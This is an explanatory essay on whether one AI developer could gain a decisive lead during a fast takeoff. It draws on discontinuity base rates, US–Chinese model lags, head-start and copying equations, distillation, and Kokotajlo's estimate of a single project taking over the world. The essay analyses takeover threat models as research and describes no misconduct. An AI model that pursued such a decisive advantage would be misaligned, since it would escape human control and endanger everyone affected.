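- The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but mainly because its engineer wanted to build something enormous. It lost money for years.
- The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it sacrificed accuracy and explosive power.
- The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a big jump in crossing speed because planes had been getting faster for years before they could fly that far.
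- The first intercontinental missiles were a jump for much the same reason. Grace thinks that somebody following the progress of rockets could have predicted it.

The remaining events were the building of an Egyptian pyramid and the laying of two telegraph cables across the Atlantic. People were already using the telegraph on land.

The results give some support to Christiano's view that people miss fewer large gains in the things they care about most. Jumps were especially common in individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, which are only part of what makes a product useful. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. But Grace didn't directly test whether more effort makes progress smoother.

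Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace cautioned that this was a quick observation that somebody should check. If this pattern applies to AI, a discovery that puts one project ahead could also give it a shorter doubling time, as in the last row of the table above.

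### Does this base rate fit AI?

The answer depends partly on how one calculates the base rate. The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, which is a 1% chance per decade. But these discontinuities accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. People who expect the next decade of AI to contain far more than ten ordinary years of progress should give more weight to the 14%. Both numbers are probably too high for a typical technology because of how AI Impacts chose the trends.

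A more serious problem is that a jump can be very important for AI without being large by AI Impacts' standards. If capability doubles every six months, ten years of progress is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. A two-year jump would give a project 16 times its rivals' capability, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it as substantial.

The investigation covered two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition. Chess programs had no discontinuity of ten years or more, but they did make about five years of progress at once in 2007. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend. On a measure that doubles every six months, a five-year jump would be a thousandfold lead. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore good evidence against an AI that comes out of nowhere, but much weaker evidence against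 a lead of this size.

A jump is also hard to identify when progress is already accelerating. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time, assuming ships had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing hyperbolically, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI progress is also accelerating, an advance that looks like a brilliant discovery may be only slightly ahead of schedule.

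### Is AI a special case?

AI could still be an exception, as nuclear weapons were. But AI Impacts earlier reviewed the main reasons to expect a jump near AGI and found none of them convincing.

| Reason to expect a jump | Main objection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the brain separated humans from apes | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans do well, and groups with language may matter more than clever individuals | Weak, but more research could change this |
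| AI can improve itself | Feedback loops are common, and very few go fast and far enough to dominate | Weak without evidence of an unusually strong loop |
| Intelligence may need only one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| A developer can quickly make many copies of the first AGI | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse | Confused, unless something else has already caused a jump |
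| AGI may start high | An important new ability should also improve older measures, such as profit | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero, a program that mastered several games, may have been a jump | One case says little about the rest of AI | Not investigated |
| An AI that matches people at everything will be far better at some things | People can use a computer's strengths before it replaces them | Answered, unless AI is unusual in this respect |
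| A small improvement may cross a valuable threshold | People will spend more to reach the threshold, which uses up much of the gain | Weak |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | People differ widely in skill, and AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times | Weak |

AI Impacts' objection about copies has held up well, since each new language model has mostly replaced a slightly worse one. Its treatment of self-improvement needs updating. It said it might change its mind if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Several such models now exist, but they don't settle the matter, because whether they show progress speeding up or slowing down depends on small changes in their assumptions.

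The objection to starting high depends on what people measure. An AI that could suddenly do something very profitable would show up in profits, as AI Impacts says, but only after its owners started selling it. A company that kept the AI for its own research could make a large jump in capability long before the jump showed in its accounts.

### How have the predictions fared?

The debates from 2008 to 2011 were about the whole future of AI, but we can now judge some of the disagreements. Neither man made many precise predictions, so the scores below involve some interpretation.

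| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Would AI systems become similar enough for developers to share improvements? | Unlikely | Likely | Hanson was right |
| Would powerful AI need a lot of computing power? | Not necessarily | Yes | Hanson was closer |
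| Would AI need the knowledge that people had accumulated? | Not much | Yes | Mixed, but better for Hanson in language models |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, mostly from many small ones | Mixed |

Yudkowsky was also right to expect machine learning before software copies of human brains. But Hanson did better on the questions that matter most for whether one project could pull far ahead.

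In 2008, AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky thought that an improvement to one system would be hard to transfer to another. Now almost all leading language models use some version of the transformer. An improvement to the transformer could help with speech, images and text, and any competing company that knew how it worked could use it. Directly transferring what one trained model has learned into another is still difficult, especially if they didn't start from the same partly trained model. But a project with a better method can no longer count on its rivals' systems being too different to use it.

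Yudkowsky thought that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but researchers made progress with far larger machines. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson had expected the main successes to come when cheaper hardware let people use old methods on a larger scale. AlexNet was a good example, because its designers made an existing type of neural network much larger by running it on graphics chips.

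Ideas are still important. Amodei guesses that better methods have been doubling the efficiency of training just as fast. But many of the best ideas are of little use without large computers, so a small team with a brilliant insight would probably need a rich partner to apply it. The project most likely to make a large jump is therefore a company that already has a great many chips, and such a company probably has a lead for other reasons.

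AI systems differ in how much they rely on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did without it, and Hanson replied that his theory had always allowed a narrow tool to improve quickly. DeepMind's later program for *StarCraft II*, a more complicated game with hidden information, began by imitating human players. Language models depend on human writing even more heavily. They are also much more general than any game-playing program, so they are better evidence about what a leading AI project needs.

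### One big insight or many small ones?

The transformer is the best recent example of a big insight. It is a fairly simple design that made possible most of the language models that followed. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, so the jump in understanding did not stay within one company.

Since then, much of the progress has come from scale and accumulated engineering. GPT-3 was similar to GPT-2 but had about a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to hundreds of small advances. This is closer to Hanson's picture, although a company that kept hundreds of small advances secret could still build a considerable lead.

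Small advances can also add up to sudden changes in what an AI can do. Astral Codex Ten reports a discussion of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict when a model would become useful. The abilities people cared about appeared unexpectedly, even though perplexity improved smoothly.

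A project might therefore seem to have made a breakthrough when it was only slightly ahead. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, rising from 66 to 200 in the final year and transforming society. Suppose a rival is two months behind. When the leader reaches 200, the rival is at about 167. If some decisive ability requires an IQ of 180, only the leader has it, but the rival will gain it in less than a month. Unless the leader can use that time to stop its rival or speed up its own progress, its advantage will be brief.

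Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that abilities can arrive surprisingly early. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results within days of each other, so neither was the only company with such a system for long.

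## How far ahead are the leading developers, and how fast is AI improving?

Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. Under the head-start formula, a seven-month lead at that rate gives the American leaders nearly three times the effective compute of their Chinese rivals, far less than the thousandfold leads of a very fast takeoff. Both the lag and the rate of progress are uncertain, and progress may have sped up since researchers estimated it.

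### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which tracked models from 2023 to the end of 2025 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model at the frontier of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months.

Reports from 2026 seem to conflict on the gap between American and Chinese models. In April, Caixin Global (2026) put the gap between the top models at 2.7%, citing Stanford's annual AI Index report. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% and called this the lowest on record. But in November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

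A 3% gap in score can represent several months of progress. The ECI, for example, has no natural zero. Epoch set one model at 130 and another at 150, and scored all the others relative to those two. On that scale, 3% of a score of 169 is about five points, or roughly four months of progress at the recent trend. The Stanford and China Daily figures may use other scales, but the head-start formula takes a length of time, so any percentage gap in score has to be converted first.

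Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also indicate how far behind the followers are, since the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous study. Its criterion for catching up was lenient. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the lag to six months.

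The lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good example:

- On a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that it matched a closed model 3.4 months older.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.
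- Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found it four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which kept their questions private, and puts the lag at four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, the private benchmarks are a better guide to how open models would perform on new research problems.

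### Turning points into months

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A gap in points therefore converts to a head start of

H = 12 × (gap in points) / 14 months

A five-point gap corresponds to about four months, and an eight-point gap to about seven. But the study that found a four-month lag between open and closed models measured an average gap of eight points, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An eight-point gap can therefore correspond to anything from four months to more than eight, depending on the method.

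Part of the difference comes from Epoch's generous test, and part from how companies release models. Suppose a leader releases a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 158 in July, and a follower releases one scoring 154 in September. The follower is eight months behind if we compare its model with the January one, but two months if we compare it with the July one. A straight line between the leader's models passes 154 in April, which makes the follower five months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these three methods and prefers the line.

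Converting a gap in scores into months also requires the right rate of improvement. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model in October scored 160, against 171 for the best closed ones. The top closed score on that index had risen from about 157 to 171 since March, or roughly 24 points a year, which makes the 11-point gap five or six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a direct estimate of six to seven months. At 14 points a year, the gap would be more than nine months.

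### How close are the top companies?

The top American companies are much closer to each other. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these ECI scores for late October:

| Model | Company | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

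OpenAI and Anthropic were level, and Google DeepMind was three points behind, or less than three months at the trend rate. Even these figures may be too precise. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. Their scores later rose by three and two points, respectively, so a difference of that size between companies means little.

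Lee also found that the models' ranking varied by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A lead in software engineering may be more useful than one in mathematics to a company trying to automate its own research.

In November, Epoch's newsletter reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the old record, which by the usual conversion is a four-month lead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI could hardly have built the model in a week, so it must already have been nearly level with Anthropic.

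Progress may also have become faster than 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 less than seven months later. If the scores are comparable, the frontier rose at about twice the earlier rate, and a five-point lead equaled only about two months of progress. This estimate is rough because Epoch revises its scores.

### What do public releases hide?

A company can use a model for months before anyone outside hears of it. Chan and colleagues note that the systems that matter most for automated research are first used inside the companies that develop them, so much of the automation could happen out of public view. Epoch gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons why the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

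The true head start is therefore

lag between public releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released an equally good one. If the leader had kept its model private for three months and the follower for one, the real lead was six months. The four-month public lag would match the real lead if both had waited equally long, and would exaggerate it if the follower had waited longer.

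The delay before a model's public release can be short. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13, although its own staff presumably had it earlier. But the faster AI improves, the larger the gap between private and public models that a given delay can hide. Over three months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.6 if it doubles every 4.6 months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every month.

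### Two results from two companies

Outsiders have had a rare look at unreleased models through their mathematical results. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI published an AI-written refutation on October 26, 2026, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model couldn't have copied OpenAI's published proof.

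The same thing happened four weeks later, on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix.

If one company had been a year ahead and had worked on these problems throughout, it should have solved them long before the other. The near-ties are therefore good evidence that neither company had a very large lead in mathematics. At a doubling time of 4.6 months, a ten-day lead would put one company's models only about 5% ahead.

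The evidence for a gap of days is much weaker. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish quickly when a rival does, which could explain why both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came out on the same day. One company may also have started work on a problem later, or used more computing power on it. And two models that solve the same problem can still differ greatly in ability, just as two students can both get full marks in an exam that one of them found easy. We can't tell from the results which company is better at AI research, or how far behind everyone else is.

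### How fast is AI improving?

No single doubling time describes AI progress, because researchers measure different things.

**Algorithmic efficiency.** Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the training compute. This is faster than Amodei's guess of fourfold, and it gives a doubling time of

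D = 12 / log₂(6) = 4.6 months

METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. But an AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful, or twice as fast at research.

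*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and 24 recruited experts chose experiments and drew conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Of these measures, it is the closest to what drives self-improvement, but the trend covers less than a year and the tasks leave out much of the work of a real laboratory.

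During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" is lower when it predicts better. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' loss over time on internal OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. METR noted that standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown.

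The loss data are a strong sign of acceleration at OpenAI, but they don't provide a value for D. Loss is not a quantity that doubles, so dividing 4.6 months by seven doesn't show that effective compute now doubles every 20 days. The figures also come from one company's models on one kind of text, and better training data for code could lower the loss without making a model equally better at everything else. The ECI frontier seems to have risen about twice as fast in 2026 as before, not seven times as fast.

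Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Falling prices let customers afford more copies of a system. But prices also depend on chips and profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how fast the best model is improving.

Outside estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

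Outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress by dividing the total improvement by the growth in compute. Suppose effective compute grew 24-fold in a year and outsiders believe that training compute grew fourfold. They would attribute the remaining factor of six to algorithms. If training compute actually only doubled, algorithms improved by a factor of twelve, and their doubling time was 3.3 months instead of 4.6. Kaplan didn't give a corrected rate, so this example shows only the direction of the error. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

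### What is a seven-month lead worth?

With a seven-month head start and sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, the lead ratio is

R = 2^(7/4.6) ≈ 2.9

Shorter doubling times make the same seven months worth much more:

| Doubling time | Lead ratio after a seven-month head start |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 |
| 4.6 months | 2.9 |
| 3 months | 5 |
| 2 months | 11 |
| 1 month | 128 |
| 3 weeks | about 1,000 |
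| 2 weeks | about 38,000 |

The calculation treats a lag in benchmark scores as a lag in algorithms. That is reasonable if the follower's methods are also seven months old. But the follower may have kept up on efficiency, like DeepSeek in Amodei's account, and trained its models with less compute. In that case the leader's advantage comes from having more chips. If the leader also has better algorithms, the two advantages multiply, so a leader with algorithms seven months ahead and twice the training compute would have 5.7 times the follower's effective compute.

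To find the doubling time that would make a lead worth a factor of 1,000, turn the formula round:

D = H / log₂(1,000) = 7 / 9.97 = 0.70 months

That is about three weeks, or 6.6 times as fast as the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Other head starts need different speeds:

| Head start | Example | Lead ratio at D = 4.6 months | Doubling time for a 1,000-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 | 1.04 | 17 hours |
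| 2.6 months | Google DeepMind in October 2026 | 1.5 | 8 days |
| 4 months | Open-weight models in early 2026 | 1.8 | 12 days |
| 7 months | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 2.9 | 3 weeks |
| 9 months | Chinese models, high estimate for 2026 | 3.9 | 4 weeks |
| 14 months | Chinese models, largest gap since 2023 | 8 | 6 weeks |

A three-week doubling time is conceivable. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Effective compute would then double about every two weeks. They assume that research doesn't get harder more quickly than past data suggest, and that nothing else slows it down.

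But the leader would need to maintain three-week doublings for seven months to be 1,000 times ahead, and the follower would have to stay seven months behind the whole time. If the leader sped up to that pace for only six weeks while the follower continued at the old one, the leader would gain two doublings and the follower about a third of one, so a 2.9-fold lead would grow to only about 9-fold.

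The table also shows that the same acceleration would produce very different leads over the two kinds of rival. If it put an American company 1,000 times ahead of a developer seven months behind, it would put the company only about 1.3 times ahead of one a week behind.

### How long were the leads in earlier races?

Bostrom compared AI with earlier contests in *Superintelligence*, which has a table of when different countries acquired strategically important technologies. The dates of the first tests, flights or deployments give these lags between the first country and the second:

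| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | under 1 month |
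| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, mid-1970s | about 5 years |

These lags depend on definitions as much as the lags between AI models do. Alan Shepard flew into space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin, but he did not orbit the Earth as Gagarin had. John Glenn, the first American to orbit, flew ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union took another two years to test a true equivalent.

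Bostrom concluded that a leading project would typically be a few months to a few years ahead. It would therefore probably be the only project undergoing takeoff if the takeoff were fast, but would probably do so alongside others if it were slow. Either outcome would be possible in a moderate takeoff.

His table is a small sample of famous military and space projects, most of them races between two superpowers. Even so, the present gaps in AI fit its range. China's seven-month lag would be unremarkable in it, while the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is at the short end, close to the gap between Gagarin's and Shepard's flights. But more can change during a gap in AI. At a doubling time of 4.6 months, the 49 months between the American and Soviet atomic bombs would allow about a 1,600-fold increase.

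### Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised decades before its rivals, but its economy grew slowly by the standards of AI. Angus Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, estimated British growth at about 2% a year from 1820 to 1870, which means a doubling every 35 years. If Britain was 30 years ahead, the formula gives a lead ratio of

2^(30/35) ≈ 1.8

Output per person is a fairer comparison for countries of different sizes. Maddison estimates that it doubled about every 55 years in Britain, so a 30-year lead would mean about 1.5 times the output per person. He estimates that British output per person was roughly 1.4 times the French level in 1820 and 1.7 times in 1870. The formula therefore gets the size of the lead about right, but it doesn't account for the lead's growth, which happened because Britain also grew faster than France over those fifty years.

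Measured in doublings, the American lead over Chinese AI is already larger than Britain's lead was. The American lead of seven months is about one and a half doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and Britain would have needed to be 53 years ahead to have the same lead in total output. But algorithmic efficiency and total output are very different measures. Britain's total output included farms and households that machines had hardly touched, and its most advanced industries grew much faster than the average. In an industry that doubled every ten years, a 30-year head start would have meant an eightfold lead.

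## What lets rivals catch up?

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo recalled that Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officers. A leading AI project would have the same problem. The head-start formula does not account for this copying because it assumes that the follower copies nothing.

To add copying, let G be the number of doublings by which the leader is ahead, which is the base-2 logarithm of the lead ratio. A twofold lead is a G of 1, and a 64-fold lead is a G of 6. Then

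rate of change of G = g + sG − dG

- **g** is the difference between the two projects' growth rates before feedback and copying, in doublings a month.
- **s** is self-reinforcement, or how much being ahead helps the leader improve faster.
- **d** is diffusion, or how much being behind helps the follower, which has more to copy.

(Mathematicians write the left-hand side as dG/dt, where the d has nothing to do with diffusion.)

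Take the earlier example of a leader that starts with twice the follower's capability and would double every four months, while the follower would double every six. Then g is 1/4 − 1/6, or 1/12 of a doubling a month. If d is larger than s, the lead settles at

G = g / (d − s)

With s at 0.05 a month and d at 0.10, that is 1.67 doublings, so the leader ends up about 3.2 times ahead and stays there. If the values of s and d are the other way round, the lead runs away:

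| Time | No feedback or copying | Copying stronger (s = 0.05, d = 0.10) | Feedback stronger (s = 0.10, d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 2 years | 8 | 2.8 | 146 |
| 3 years | 16 | 2.9 | about 23,000 |

When copying is stronger, even a large lead shrinks towards the same 3.2-fold lead. A 64-fold lead would fall to about 14-fold in 14 months. If the two projects would otherwise grow equally fast, so that g is zero, the lead eventually disappears.

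The equation treats s and d as constants, but both will change. Feedback weakens near a ceiling, and a follower may be too far behind to understand the leader's newest methods. Still, the equation shows that the two sides need to argue about whether feedback is stronger than copying.

### How do advances spread?

A published method can reach every competitor on the same day, and even a vague announcement can help them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, when DeepMind had disclosed only an outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and put more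 effort into reproducing it.

A rival that understands a new method still has to build a system that uses it. Epoch points out that even if a follower knew at once how a new model worked, it would need perhaps three months to train its own. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be eight times ahead by then. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy.

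Staff who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller competitors such as Mistral AI. But people also move to the leaders, who pay better. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Products spread ideas in both directions too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. The diffusion term in the equation, d, therefore has to be a net figure. If the leader and the follower learn equally from each other, d is zero.

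Theft is different because it can close much of the gap at once. A follower that stole the leader's current model and had the chips to run it would briefly be level with the leader. But unless it also learned how to build the next model, the gap would open again, and at the growth rates above, the leader would be twice as capable within a year. Stolen plans can also take a long time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, as Kokotajlo pointed out, and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

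### How long did it take to reproduce o1?

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several companies then raced to build their own reasoning models, so the episode is a good test of how long copying takes.

DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November and said it performed as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model*. The company released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of the full o1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 the same day and presented it as a multimodal o1, according to Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class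 Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced*.

How far behind they were depends on where the clock starts:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of the full o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 46 days |
| OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview | 69 days |
| OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 130 days |
| OpenAI's internal work, around August 2023 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | about 17 months |

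The last row relies on a comment in a 2024 forum discussion, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*. The commenter also warned that o1-preview was already out of date when DeepSeek matched it, because OpenAI was still training a much better version.

The 130-day figure is the best guide to how long copying takes, because it runs from when everybody learned that the method worked to when two rivals had a finished model. The 46-day figure is too short because the followers had already started, and the 17-month figure is too long because OpenAI spent part of that time finding out whether the idea worked at all. But a secretive leader would give its rivals no announcement to react to, so the 17-month figure may be more relevant in that case. Some followers were much faster. Epoch heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

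If capability doubles every 4.6 months, a rival that takes 130 days to copy the leader is behind by a factor of 1.9. If capability doubled every month, the same delay would put the rival behind by a factor of 19. A copying time that seems short today could therefore leave rivals far behind in a fast takeoff, unless copying also gets faster.

### Does training on a rival's outputs close the gap?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It could also let a follower gain some of a leader's abilities without repeating the research behind them.

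AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. The review found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In November 2024, only two months after o1-preview appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 examples for training a model from Alibaba. They also warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

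American companies object to the scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. By October the total had reached at least 44.8 million exchanges and four companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, whose R1 had brought Chinese AI closest to the American frontier. But according to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs too, so the Claude figures don't cover everything DeepSeek may have used.

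An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Changes in the gap over time don't settle the disagreement. SCSP estimates that the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November, but it cautions that benchmark scores can't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying and how much was their own.

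*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested distillation by training a small open model on reasoning written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The small model's score on a test of school arithmetic problems rose to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained only on questions and answers. On a harder mathematics test, it improved only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text did. A leader can therefore slow its rivals by hiding its models' reasoning, but it can't stop them learning from what it does show.

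Epoch estimates that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far, though it calls the evidence patchy. The benefit is largest on narrow tests and smaller for smaller student models. On a hard school mathematics contest, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Epoch doubts that distillation is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

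Distillation may also be getting less useful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, explains that it mostly helps early in training, when a model first learns to reason or moves into a new subject. After that, developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and learns from its own successes and failures, and this now accounts for more of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

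*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. A model that has only imitated another's behaviour tends to do badly on long tasks, which are common in research, because one small mistake can lead it into a situation its examples never covered. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a model developer, concludes that distillation is helpful but far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

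The American government still takes the threat of distillation seriously. A White House memorandum in April 2026 accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, connected this to self-improvement, noting that MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If distillation gives a follower an AI just good enough to do research, the follower can start its own self-improvement loop without distilling everything the leader's model can do.

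### Kokotajlo's case for a lasting lead

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world. If a 30-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution, a project would need a lead of three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times.

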